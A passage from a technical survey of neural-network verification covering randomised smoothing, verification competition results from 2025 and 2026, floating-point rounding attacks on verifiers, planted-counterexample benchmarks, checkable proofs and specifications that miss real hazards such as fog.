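Randomised smoothing uses sampling to prove local robustness. It replaces a classifier by a new one, which adds random Gaussian noise to the input many times and returns the label that the original classifier gives most often. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that if the winning label has a probability p above 1/2, no change to the input within a Euclidean distance of

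R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

can alter the smoothed classifier's decision. Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise in each coordinate. Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ reverses it, so that Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.977) is about 2.

The proof covers every perturbation because it assumes the least favourable classifier. Consider all the points to which the original classifier gives the winning label. Noise centred on the input lands among them with probability p. An attacker who moves the input by a distance r moves the centre of the noise too, which changes that probability. Of all sets that start with probability p, the one that loses most is a half-space, the set of points on one side of a flat boundary, when the attacker moves straight towards the boundary. Its probability falls to

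Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ)

and this stays above 1/2 as long as r is less than σΦ⁻¹(p). Any other set loses less, and so does a move in any other direction. The argument uses nothing about the network except p, so the same formula applies to a network of any size or design.

In the running example, we label outputs of at most 1.5 "low" and larger ones "high", and we allow noise to move inputs outside the square. With σ = 0.5, the network labels about 92% of noisy copies of the centre "low". Since Φ⁻¹(0.92) is about 1.41, the smoothed classifier returns "low" everywhere within 0.70 of the centre. The original network's output first exceeds 1.5 at a distance of 0.75. The two distances are close because the boundary between the labels is nearly flat.

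In practice p is unknown, so a program estimates it by sampling. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025) uses the standard procedure, which draws 100 noisy copies of the input to pick the label that is likely to be most common, then 10,000 fresh copies to find a lower bound on that label's probability at 99.9% confidence. The second set must be fresh because a label can be the most common in the first set partly by luck. If the lower bound is not above 1/2, the procedure abstains.

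The zero-failure formula limits the radius. If the network classifies all 100,000 copies the same way, the lower bound on p at 99.9% confidence is 0.001^(1/100,000), or 0.99993. With σ = 0.5, this gives a radius of about 1.9. A million copies with the same result would raise it only to about 2.2. More noise gives a larger radius for the same p, but it makes the images harder to recognise.

### The cost and reach of smoothing

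The base classifier must classify images despite heavy noise. An image of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours consists of 150,528 numbers. Noise with σ = 0.5 moves the image by a Euclidean distance of about 194, a hundred times the largest radius that can be certified with 100,000 samples. Developers therefore train the classifier on noisy images or put a denoiser in front of it. Carlini and colleagues introduced a popular version of the denoising method in 2022, using a diffusion model, a type of image generator that learns to remove noise. Hedayatnia and colleagues found that the denoiser estimates the noise inaccurately, which shifts the images away from those the classifier was trained on. They searched for noise that made this shift especially harmful and trained the classifier on the resulting images.

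The table gives certified accuracy on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Each figure is the share of images that the smoothed classifier labels correctly with a certified radius of at least the stated size.

| Radius | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues, fine-tuned | 68% | 59% | 49% | 39% | 32% | 22% |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues | 74% | 64% | 56% | 40% | 38% | 29% |

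On ImageNet, Hedayatnia and colleagues compare their results, which they describe as state of the art, with only this one earlier method. They tested 100 images, so a difference of a few points may be due to chance. The largest radii are also close to the maximum that the number of sampled copies allows. With σ = 1 and 10,000 copies, a radius of 3.0 requires that at most three copies disagree.

Each certificate takes a lot of computation. Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026), in *RRISE*, calculate from the figures of Cohen and colleagues that certifying one ImageNet image with 100,000 samples took about 110 seconds on one graphics processor, so 50,000 images would take more than 1,500 hours. A smoothed classifier also has to sample in use, because its decision is a vote. A prediction without a certificate needs fewer samples, but it still requires running the network many times instead of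 once.

Two recent methods reduce this computation. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces much of the sampling with a calculation that passes the noise through a linear approximation of the network. It reports certification nearly ten times faster than standard smoothing on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with higher certified accuracy. Park and colleagues train a second network, the surrogate, to predict the winning label's probability in a single run. They then use conformal prediction to find how much to subtract from its predictions so that they are rarely too high. Certified accuracy stayed within 0.84 percentage points of standard smoothing with up to 10,000 samples per image. Because preparing the surrogate also takes computation, the method saves computation overall only after about 100,000 predictions.

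With either method, a Euclidean radius R guarantees an L∞ radius of only R/√d for an input with d numbers. Within a Euclidean radius of 3.0, an attacker can change one number in an ImageNet image a great deal, or all 150,528 equally by about 0.008, which is two steps on a scale of 0 to 255. Guaranteeing RobustBench's L∞ radius of eight steps would require a Euclidean radius of 1.7 on CIFAR-10, which is achievable for some images. On ImageNet it would require 12, far larger than any radius in the table.

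### When an attacker chooses the input

Researchers disagree on whether a small failure probability is enough. Webb and colleagues argue that the share of inputs that violate a property is more informative than a verifier's pass-or-fail result, because a network fails verification whether it violates the property on one input in a billion or on half of them. Marzari and colleagues add that engineers can use this share to choose the safest of several networks when all of them violate the property.

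This reasoning assumes that inputs arrive at random. An attacker searches for failing inputs, so whether the search can reach them matters much more than their share of the profile. Suppose the running example had to keep y strictly below 2. It would fail only on the right-hand edge of the square, which has no area, so its failure probability would be zero. PGD would still find a violation from 75% of starting points.

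In high dimension, most inputs are fairly close to a failure even when the failure probability is very low. Suppose the inputs follow a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation σ in each coordinate, and fail with probability λ. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, at least half of all inputs then lie within −σΦ⁻¹(λ) of a failing one, whatever the shape of the failing set, where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. This distance is 3.1σ for a failure probability of one in a thousand and 6σ for one in a billion, so making failures a million times rarer only about doubles it. Both distances are small compared with the length of a typical input, which is about 55σ for inputs with 3,072 numbers, as in CIFAR-10. Real photographs do not follow a Gaussian distribution, so these figures are only a guide, but they help to explain how a network can be accurate on random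 images and still be easy to attack.

Whether a probabilistic guarantee survives an attack depends on what it treats as random.

| Method | What is random | Does it cover an input altered by an attacker? |
|---|---|---|
| Adding up boxes | The input | No |
| Tests without failure | The input and the test sample | No |
| Conformal prediction | The input and the calibration set | No |
| Randomised smoothing | Noise that the defender adds | Yes, within the radius |
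| Smoothing with a surrogate | The noise, the input and the calibration set | Not if the surrogate answers on the altered input |

Standard smoothing withstands the attacker because the defender draws new noise after the attacker chooses the input. The surrogate's calibration holds only for inputs from the same source as its calibration images, which excludes altered images.

The failure probability is a reasonable measure for sensor noise, or for aircraft when nobody is steering them to exploit the network's weak points. Certified accuracy suits cases where attacks are possible, because it treats the image as random but assumes the worst perturbation within the radius. The figure of 74% at radius 0.5 comes from 100 random images. Leaving aside the small chance of error in each certificate, this result gives 95% confidence that at least 66% of such images are classified correctly and remain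 so under every change within that radius.

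## How do the four compare on the same networks, and how do their costs grow?

The table compares the main methods in the four families. The last column gives an example of the kind and size of network each method has handled.

| Method | What it establishes | What it assumes | What drives the cost | Networks handled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing: gradient attack | A counterexample, or nothing | Nothing, since anyone can check a counterexample | Steps and restarts | Large image classifiers |
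| Formal verification: complete search | A proof for the whole region, or a counterexample | A correct verifier, including its arithmetic | Neurons that can switch within the region, exponentially in the worst case | 300 neurons over wide regions, 138 million parameters over some small ones |
| Optimisation: relaxation without splits | A bound on the worst case, often loose | The same | Size of the network | Image classifiers with millions of parameters |
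| Optimisation: Lipschitz search | The worst case to within a chosen gap | A steepness constant that is large enough | Inputs that may vary, exponentially | Digit classifiers with eight free pixels |
| Probabilistic: adding up boxes | Certain bounds on the failure probability | The stated input distribution | Number of inputs, exponentially | 10,000 neurons with four inputs |
| Probabilistic: random tests | A bound on the failure probability, with a confidence level | Independent tests from the operational profile and a way to judge each output | Rarity of the failures to rule out | Any network that can run |
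| Probabilistic: randomised smoothing | A constant decision within a Euclidean radius, with a confidence level | That the system uses the smoothed classifier | Noisy copies per input | ImageNet classifiers with 150,528 inputs |

Even on one small network, the running time depends heavily on the question. In 2026, Ladner and colleagues recorded α,β-CROWN proving many ACAS Xu properties in about two seconds each and finding several counterexamples in about a third of a second. Boetius and colleagues' tool needed an hour to bound how often one of these networks violates Property 2 to within 0.6 percentage points. Running the network on about 9,200 random inputs would give an estimate with a similar margin in well under a second, but the estimate would hold only with 95% confidence, whereas the bounds that the tool computes by splitting boxes are certain.

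### The 2026 competition

Each year since 2020, the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition has compared many tools on a shared set of problems. The organisers presented the latest results in Lisbon in July 2026. Thirteen tools entered, and the main track, called the regular track, had 3,373 problems in 24 benchmarks. Each problem consisted of a network, a property and a time limit, and the limits averaged 141 seconds. Each team chose one of three types of rented machine, all at the same price, which had either many ordinary processors or fewer plus a graphics processor.

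A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and loses 150 for a wrong answer, so one error cancels 15 correct answers. It gets no extra points for speed within the time limit. On each benchmark, the best tool then receives a score of 100 and the others receive a proportional share, with negative totals counting as zero. A benchmark with 12 problems therefore counts as much as one with 1,080.

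| Tool | Main technique | Score out of 2,400 | Proved | Refuted | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | Linear bounds with branch and bound | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | A mixture of techniques | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| PyRAT | Zonotopes with branch and bound | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | Clause learning with bounds | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| SuperSimple | Attack, then relaxation | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |
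| SobolBox | Sampling with local search | 450.8 | 204 | 355 | 2 |

The last column counts invalid counterexamples as well as false proofs. The tool Agate received 955 penalties and a score of zero, which its developer blames on a late bug that corrupted its counterexamples.

Two researchers at Stony Brook University built Vibecheck, the newcomer among the leaders, in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It combines zonotopes, star sets, mixed-integer programming and branch and bound. It came within 3% of α,β-CROWN, which builds on papers going back to 2018.

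SuperSimple, a baseline that finished ninth, is useful for comparing the families because it does no branching. It runs a PGD attack, then tries CROWN and α-CROWN bounds, and stops if they fail. On the 16 benchmarks where it solved anything, it found 93% as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN but only 34% as many proofs. A plain attack thus finds most of the counterexamples that the best verifier finds, and branch and bound mainly adds proofs.

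Both percentages depend on the choice of problems. Most of SuperSimple's counterexamples came from safeNLP, a benchmark of small text classifiers, and without it the 93% falls to 81%. The designers of two image benchmarks had removed the properties that CROWN could prove by itself, which lowers the 34%. On SoundnessBench, whose designers hid some counterexamples where PGD is unlikely to find them, SuperSimple found none and α,β-CROWN found 45.

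### The 2025 competition and the tool that samples

The 2025 competition had 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks, and seven tools completed it. The points system was the same, but Kaulen and colleagues scored the results under two rules. Under the exact rule, a counterexample counted only if it violated the property when the organisers ran it again. The other rule allowed it to miss by up to one millionth, because rounding can differ between machines.

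| Tool | Score, exact rule | Score, with tolerance | Proved, exact rule | Refuted | Wrong, exact rule | Wrong, with tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,566.9 | 1,600.0 | 1,493 | 1,082 | 0 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,430.2 | 1,360.1 | 1,382 | 1,055 | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 1,228.4 | 1,218.5 | 1,074 | 1,018 | 0 | 2 |
| SobolBox | 593.3 | 529.0 | 1,122 | 317 | 55 | 437 |

SobolBox appears to prove more properties than PyRAT, but it never proves anything in the sense used for the other tools. It treats the network as a black box and works as follows:

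1. Spread points over the input region using a Sobol sequence, which fills a space more evenly than random points do.
2. From the points with the highest and lowest outputs, search nearby for outputs that are higher or lower still.
3. If any point violates the property, report it as a counterexample.
4. Otherwise, treat the lowest and highest outputs found as the network's range. If that range excludes a violation, report that the property holds.

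The last step is unsound because the range contains only the outputs that the search has reached. SobolBox's developer calls these verdicts high-confidence but unsound.

This can go wrong in the running example. Suppose the network is the version that rounds each input to the nearest 0.1, t = 1.98, and the tool uses 16 points whose x1 values run from −1 to 0.875 in equal steps. The highest output among these points is 1.8, where x1 is 0.875. The local search can't find a higher one, because tiny changes to the input leave the output the same. The tool would report that the property holds, although every input with x1 above 0.95 violates it.

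The organisers can identify a false proof only if some tool supplies a valid counterexample. On safeNLP, many counterexamples from other tools narrowly failed the exact rule. Allowing the tolerance made them valid, and they contradicted another 382 of SobolBox's proofs. This raised SobolBox's error count from 55 to 437, although its answers had not changed. Its overall score fell by only 64 points because a benchmark score cannot go below zero. It stayed in seventh place, so the ranking does not reflect the 382 additional errors.

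NNV, the star-set tool, also has a method based on conformal prediction, which gives only probabilistic guarantees. On the CIFAR-100 benchmark of photographs in 100 classes, NNV reported 190 of 200 properties as proved and found no counterexamples. It had the top score under the exact rule, but when the tolerance was applied, 19 of those proofs counted as wrong and its score was zero. This pattern suggests NNV used the conformal method there, although the results do not record which method produced each answer.

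Sampling tools find real counterexamples. In 2026, SobolBox refuted 355 properties with only two wrong answers, though it reported no safeNLP property as proved that year. Its main limit is the number of inputs, because its sampling method handles at most 21,201 dimensions. *BoxRL-NNV* (2025) presents a similar tool that spreads its sample points differently, and notes that sampling can take a lot of computation when there are very many inputs.

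### Size and difficulty

Parameter count is a poor predictor of how hard a network is to verify. The table, ordered by network size, shows how many problems the four leading tools solved in 2026.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Problems | α,β-CROWN | Vibecheck | PyRAT | NeuralSAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of a quadrotor controller | 275 | 6 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 8 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 186 | 186 | 186 | 183 |
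| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 123 | 111 | 70 | 63 |
| Traffic signs, binarised networks | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,288 | 45 | 36 | 22 | 1 | 0 |
| TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 | 177 | 178 | 110 | 136 |
| VGG-16 | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 18 | 16 | 15 | 15 |

VGG-16 has about 10,000 times as many parameters as an ACAS Xu network, yet α,β-CROWN solved every problem on both. Some of the VGG-16 properties allow only one pixel to change. Each neuron in the first layer takes input from a 3-by-3 patch of the image, so one pixel affects just nine of that layer's 50,176 positions. The effect spreads in later layers, but far fewer neurons can switch between active and inactive than when every pixel varies. Other VGG-16 properties do let every pixel vary. However, the VGG-16 benchmark has only 18 problems, so it is weak evidence of how often a verifier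 would succeed on such networks.

The vision transformers are about 2,000 times smaller than VGG-16 but much harder to verify. A transformer lets each part of an image influence the others through attention, which multiplies quantities that both depend on the input and passes them through smooth curves. A verifier can't make these operations exactly linear by fixing each one as on or off. The problems are hard even though the benchmark's designers had already cut the networks down to two or three layers and each colour value may change by only one step in 255. Part of the difficulty arises because the designers removed images on which PGD succeeded or simple bounds gave a proof. In 2025 α,β-CROWN solved 125 of the 200 problems, so a further year of development brought no visible progress on this benchmark.

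Another tool, ACT, received credit for all 200 transformer problems in 2026, but the benchmark had so few counterexamples left that a false proof would probably go unnoticed. Ladner and colleagues warn that the benchmark may not reveal unsound verifiers. On a benchmark of distorted digits, ACT found only one of the eight available counterexamples and received penalties on seven problems.

ReluSplitter, a tool for generating benchmarks, makes the same point about size by a different route. It rewrites a network so that the function stays the same but more neurons can switch. The running example shows the idea. In the region of radius 0.1 around (0.5, 0.25), the sum s1 runs from 0.55 to 0.95, so the first neuron is always active and simply outputs s1. The designer of a harder problem could replace it with

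ReLU(s1 − 0.75) − ReLU(0.75 − s1) + 0.75

which also equals s1, but uses two neurons that both switch in the middle of the region. If the second neuron, whose sum is centred on 0.25, gets the same treatment, the best bound from triangle relaxations rises from 1.2 to 1.3. The largest output is still 1.2, but a verifier now has to split to prove it. On 120 problems that included networks rewritten in this way, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all of them in 2026, while PyRAT solved 94.

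### Networks that control physical systems

A controller's output affects its next input, so verifying the network alone shows little about how the machine it controls will behave. Several benchmarks therefore combine the controller, a model of the system's motion and the safety condition into one larger network that an ordinary verifier can analyse.

The quadrotor benchmark in the table is an example. Its developers trained a network to imitate a drone's motion, together with a controller and a Lyapunov function, which is similar to a measure of energy. If the function's value always falls as the drone moves, the drone settles into a stable state. The network has just 275 parameters, but only α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 80 problems. NNV solved nine, PyRAT eight and the other tools none.

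Other control problems were easier. Nine tools solved all 60 problems in a benchmark on an aircraft that uses camera images to steer along a taxiway. In another benchmark, cersyve, the tools check whether a safety certificate holds over the whole range of a system's states, rather than near chosen examples. The systems have two to six state variables. Three tools solved all 12 problems, and PyRAT and the zonotope-based tool CORA solved 11 each.

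On the 50 problems of an adaptive cruise control benchmark introduced in 2026, α,β-CROWN proved 34 properties and refuted 16, while Vibecheck and PyRAT each proved 32 and refuted 17. Since 34 and 17 add up to 51, at least one problem must have received both verdicts. The organisers penalised neither verdict, presumably because under the 2026 rules a counterexample that narrowly fails when replayed earns credit but does not overturn another tool's proof.

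### What more computation buys

Graphics processors have greatly reduced verification time. *Out of the Shadows* (2025) reports that using one cut CORA's verification time by 82.8% on ACAS Xu and 89.8% on safeNLP, making it roughly six and ten times faster. The paper also tests narrowing the input region to the part that could still contain a counterexample. This makes each step take longer, but the longest verification time fell by 53.5% on ACAS Xu and 37.7% on safeNLP.

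Such gains do not change how the running time grows. If each additional neuron that can switch doubles the running time, a tenfold speedup allows only about three more of them in the same time. Better bounds can help more, because they remove whole branches of the search.

Some images remain slow to verify even on networks trained to be easy to verify, as a 2026 benchmark shows. Its designer ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each of six such networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Of the 60,000 runs, 2,994 (just under 5%) timed out, taking about 832 hours in total. The table gives the results for the four CIFAR-10 networks.

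| Radius | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | Standard width | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| 8/255 | Standard width | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |

At a radius of 2/255, widening the network more than doubled the share of timeouts. At 8/255, widening didn't change that share, and timeouts were rarer even though the region is four times as wide in every direction. Training for the larger radius probably keeps more neurons fixed across the region, but it also makes ordinary accuracy much lower.

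The timeouts also make it impossible to rank the two networks by robustness at 2/255. The standard network has the higher certified accuracy, but if every image that timed out is robust, the true robust accuracy would be 72.62% for the standard network and 74.61% for the wide one. The wide network may therefore be less robust or just harder to verify.

For the competition, the designer selected 60 of these problems, including 18 that had timed out. With about six minutes per problem, α,β-CROWN solved 38, Vibecheck 33, NeuralSAT 20 and PyRAT 16.

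### Different tools solve different problems

The tools' results vary widely between benchmarks, which the overall ranking does not show. Of 100 logical formulas encoded as networks in 2026, CORA solved 99 and nnenum solved 31. On networks that predict when an aircraft part will wear out, nnenum solved all 62 problems, while CORA solved 45 and found none of the 17 counterexamples. The overall winner, α,β-CROWN, did not come first on every benchmark. On TinyImageNet, Vibecheck proved as many properties as α,β-CROWN and refuted one more.

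Times differ just as much within a single benchmark. On one ACAS Xu problem, nnenum took 0.99 seconds and PyRAT took 2.06, but on another, nnenum took 77.5 seconds and PyRAT took 1.93. An engineer with a particular network can therefore learn more by trying several verifiers on it than by choosing the competition winner. Running them side by side may also settle properties that any one of them would not settle alone.

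The competition results are also better than most users should expect at first, because the teams tuned their tools' settings, often separately for each benchmark. Users who verify a new network have no earlier editions of the same benchmark to tune on. The organisers want to reduce this tuning in future, and NeuralSAT's developers say that it already runs without any.

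## When is a guarantee false, or true of the wrong thing?

A competition tool lost points for a wrong answer only when the organisers could show that it was wrong. Most users have nobody to check answers for them. A guarantee can fail them because the stated claim is false, or because it is true but has little to do with the hazard they are worried about.

| Method | How the claim can be false | How a true claim can miss the hazard |
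|---|---|---|
| Testing: a reported failure | Wrong expected answer, or a failure that occurs only on the test machine | The input never arises in use |
| Formal verification | Rounding errors, or a fault in the verifier | The region leaves out realistic changes |
| Optimisation | The same, or a steepness constant that is too small | The same |
| Probabilistic: random tests | Bad luck, dependent tests or selective reporting | The tests follow the wrong distribution |
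| Probabilistic: randomised smoothing | Bad luck, or noise that is not exactly Gaussian | The system runs the original classifier |

The confidence level limits how often bad luck produces a false bound, but only if the tester reports every result. Suppose a network fails on 4% of inputs. A batch of 100 random tests has a 1.7% chance of containing no failures, which would support a false bound of 3% on the failure rate. A tester who runs 20 batches has a 29% chance of getting at least one such batch, and could report only that one.

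### Proofs about exact arithmetic

Most verifiers treat a network as a function of real numbers, but the computer that runs it uses floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds after every step.

In the running example, the requirement that y is at most 2 holds for all real inputs in the square, but it can fail on a computer that rounds. Suppose the computer keeps three significant digits and rounds halves up. At the input (1, 0.0054), the two sums are 1.0054 and 0.9946, which it stores as 1.01 and 0.995. It then rounds their total, 2.005, to 2.01.

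Real computers keep more digits, so rounding matters only where the margin is close to zero. An attacker can look for such places. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, did this with MIPVerify, a complete verifier based on mixed-integer programming:

1. Darken a test image until the verifier can only just prove robustness around it.
2. Use the verifier to find an image in the perturbation region with almost the lowest possible margin.
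3. Make tiny random changes to patches of that image, keeping those that lower the margin on the actual hardware, until the label changes.

The changes in step 3 are at most 0.0000002 on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1. Jia and Rinard used 64 images and five ways of computing the same network, two on ordinary processors and three on graphics processors. They found an image that contradicted the verifier's proof in 82 of the 320 combinations. One fast graphics-processor method with larger rounding errors accounted for 32 of these. The attack used images that were close to failing, so the 82 in 320 rate does not show how often ordinary proofs are false.

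Loose bounds give some protection against false proofs caused by rounding error. CROWN proved robustness for 29 of the 32 original digit images but for none of the darkened ones, because its bounds are too loose when the true margin is almost zero. This protection disappears if an attacker designs the network. Jia and Rinard built a network in which one neuron's sum comes right up to zero but never exceeds it in exact arithmetic. CROWN proved that the neuron always stays inactive, but on all five implementations, rounding errors could activate it and change the label.

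*Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* shows how an attacker can exploit rounding inside the verifier to add a backdoor, a hidden trigger for bad behaviour, to any network without the verifier detecting it. Double precision keeps about 16 digits, so (1 + 10^17) − 10^17 gives 0 because the 1 is too small to register, but 1 + (10^17 − 10^17) gives 1. Suppose the last layer of the running example adds 10^17 to y and then subtracts it. A verifier that works in that order calculates an output of 0 everywhere and "proves" that y is at most 1.5, but the output can still reach 2 in a deployed system that cancels the large numbers first.

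The paper defends against this attack by changing the weights very slightly. Here, changing one of the large weights by one part in a billion would leave a difference of 100 million, which would make the trick obvious. The paper conjectures that other numerical attacks are possible.

An attacker can also mislead a verifier whose own arithmetic is faultless. In 2025 researchers designed networks that behave well in full precision but flip their labels in one particular deployment environment, and these mislead every sound verifier the researchers knew of. The same sum shows how this could work. Suppose the attacker adds this term to the output of the running example:

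1 − ((1 + 10^17) − 10^17)

In exact arithmetic, the term is 0 and the maximum of y is still 2. On a machine that calculates in the order written, the term is 1 and y reaches 3. A sound verifier proves that y never exceeds 2 in exact arithmetic, but the machine computes a different function.

Randomised smoothing has a similar gap. Its proof assumes noise from a true Gaussian distribution, but a computer can draw only from a finite list of values.

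### One counterexample, two machines

Networks that nobody has tampered with also behave differently on different hardware. In the 2025 competition, Kaulen and colleagues found, for the first time, counterexamples that violated a property on one machine but satisfied it on another. The input (1, 0.0054) does this in the running example. A machine that keeps four digits stores the sums as 1.005 and 0.9946, and their total rounds to exactly 2, which the property allows.

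Adding a tolerance as a remedy changes the property being checked. If the organisers accept a counterexample that misses by up to 0.01, then (0.998, 0), where y is 1.996, counts as a violation of "y is at most 2". One tool can then have a valid proof and another a valid counterexample for the same property. For 2026, Ladner and colleagues therefore replayed every counterexample with fixed versions of the software and allowed no tolerance on the input. A counterexample that misses by at most 0.0001 in the output can earn credit, but it does not overturn a proof. The organisers acknowledge that these rules make borderline verdicts reproducible, but that the verdicts can still depend on the machine.

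Users rely on the network as it runs on the deployed machine. Tests run on that machine include its rounding errors, which is an advantage over a proof that assumes exact arithmetic. Tests run on a workstation lack this advantage if the product uses a different chip.

### Planting counterexamples to expose faulty verifiers

False proofs also come from ordinary programming errors. Leading verifiers have around 20,000 lines of code, and errors in it can be hard to notice. In 2023 Marabou reported a proof for every problem in a benchmark of vision transformers. The proofs were unsound, but no tool had found a counterexample.

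Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) dealt with this in *SoundnessBench* by planting known counterexamples in networks during training. They trained each network to misclassify the planted inputs by a small margin and to resist PGD everywhere else in the region, two aims that conflict. They then discarded every planted counterexample that could be found by AutoAttack or by PGD with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each. This left 206 counterexamples in 26 small networks, each a case in which a network survived strong attacks without being robust. In the two networks they measured, with regions of radius 0.5 and 0.2, the planted inputs were on average less than 0.001 from the decision boundary.

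Any proof of one of these properties must be false. Of the four verifiers tested, three produced false proofs:

- α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT each "proved" all ten false properties on two networks with average pooling, a layer that replaces patches of an image with their averages. Both tools used the same library, which wrongly assumed that the patches never overlap. Its developers have since fixed the fault.
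- The 2023 version of Marabou "proved" 29 of 30 false properties on three networks, one with a smooth activation function and two transformers. Its developers suspect the connection to an external solver, but the cause is unknown.

PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou gave no false proofs, although that version of Marabou could not handle transformers, and neither could PyRAT.

A user who ran both α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT on the pooling networks would have seen them agree on a false result. Butler and Finelli's objection to redundant software, that separate programs can share mistakes, therefore also applies to verifiers.

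### Sound rounding

A verifier can protect its bounds from its own rounding errors by always rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up. For its guarantee to cover the deployed network, it must also allow for that network's rounding errors. PyRAT's developers say that it maintains floating-point soundness. Jia and Rinard warn that such a guarantee holds only for the implementation that the verifier models, so a faster convolution algorithm or a lower-precision chip can invalidate it. They also reject proving robustness at radius 0.1 and claiming it only at 0.09999. Nobody has shown that this margin covers the error, and an attacker who designs the network can make the error larger.

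Another solution is to restrict the network's exact outputs to multiples of a coarse step. If the accumulated rounding error is always less than half a step, rounding to the nearest multiple removes the error, so the verifier and the deployed network agree exactly. Developers have to build the network this way from the start, and Jia and Rinard note that researchers have studied robust training much less for such networks.

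### Proofs that a separate program checks

When Marabou finds that a property holds, it can also produce a proof for a separate program to check. This proof is a tree of all the case splits, with a list of multipliers for each leaf. In the running example with t = 2, consider the leaf where both neurons are active. The network's equations there are

- y − h1 − h2 = 0
- h1 − x1 − x2 = 0
- h2 − x1 + x2 = 0

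Multiplying each by 1 and adding them gives y − 2x1 = 0. A violation needs y > 2, but x1 is at most 1, so the left-hand side would be greater than 0. The list (1, 1, 1) therefore proves that this leaf contains no violation. Finding such a list takes a linear programming solver, but checking it takes only multiplication and addition. Farkas' lemma guarantees that a suitable list exists whenever the linear constraints have no solution. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) explains that if rounding errors lead the verifier to a false result, the check fails and the user gets a warning.

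The proofs are large, mainly because the verifier also stores a list for each bound it tightens. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* removes the lists that the final contradictions do not need. The table gives averages per proof.

| Benchmark | Neurons | Lists before | Lists after | Checking time before | Checking time after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| safeNLP | 128 | 55,067 | 10,119 | 5.9 s | 1.0 s |
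| cersyve | 65–198 | 163,592 | 51,284 | 13.8 s | 2.6 s |
| ACAS Xu | 300 | 302,021 | 52,890 | 66 s | 8 s |
| CORA, digits | 1,750 | 49,202 | 8,820 | 1,633 s | 266 s |

For ACAS Xu, each list can contain about 600 numbers. Without minimisation, 57 of 180 problems ran out of memory at 16 GB. With the simplest version of the method, none did, and completed proofs rose from 82 to 107. On the CORA networks, checking an original proof took longer on average than finding it.

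Minimisation does not remove the underlying growth in proof size. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) reports that the size of a proof depends heavily on the number of splits, which can be exponential in the number of neurons. If a method always gave short proofs, two classes of problems, NP and coNP, would be equal. Whether they are equal is a major open question, so such a method may well be impossible.

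The minimisation experiments included every competition benchmark that the proof-producing version of Marabou could handle reasonably well. The largest network had seven layers of 250 neurons, making it far smaller than VGG-16, which has 138 million parameters. Ladner and colleagues still describe compulsory proofs as a longer-term goal for the competition. *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* may make that easier because it defines a proof format, based on a tree of activation patterns, that different verifiers can produce efficiently.

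The checker can also contain faults. Marabou's original checker is written in C++ and uses floating-point arithmetic. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) argues that a checker is simple enough to verify formally, while a verifier usually is not. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2024) formally verifies Marabou's checking algorithm, including its use of Farkas' lemma, in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in prover. *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* also proves its checking algorithm correct.

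In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, Philipp (2026) found soundness defects in three proof checkers for general-purpose logic solvers. Philipp had AI agents write new checkers with machine-checked proofs of soundness, but still had humans review the specifications, because a correct checker will accept a valid proof of the wrong specification. It will also accept a valid proof about a network in exact arithmetic, even if the deployed network rounds its calculations.

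### Regions that leave out the hazard

Bensalem and colleagues point out that an incomplete or improper specification can cause a hazard even when nothing malfunctions. For image classifiers, even light fog can exceed the usual limit on pixel changes. If fog mixes 10% of a light grey (200 on a scale of 0 to 255) into every pixel, a black pixel rises from 0 to 20. That change exceeds the common radius of 8, so a robustness proof at that radius does not cover the foggy image.

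A slight turn of the camera is even harder to cover with an L∞ region. If it shifts the picture by one pixel, a point at the edge of a white road marking can change from black to white, a difference of 255. An L∞ region large enough to include the shifted picture then includes every possible picture, and no useful classifier gives them all the same label.

A better specification follows the physical change. For fog of density *a*, each pixel could become

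(1 − *a*) × old value + *a* × 200

A verifier can treat this formula as an extra layer whose only input is *a*, and check every density from 0 to 0.3 at once. The proof then covers uniform haze, but it does not fully cover real fog, which thickens with distance and blurs edges.

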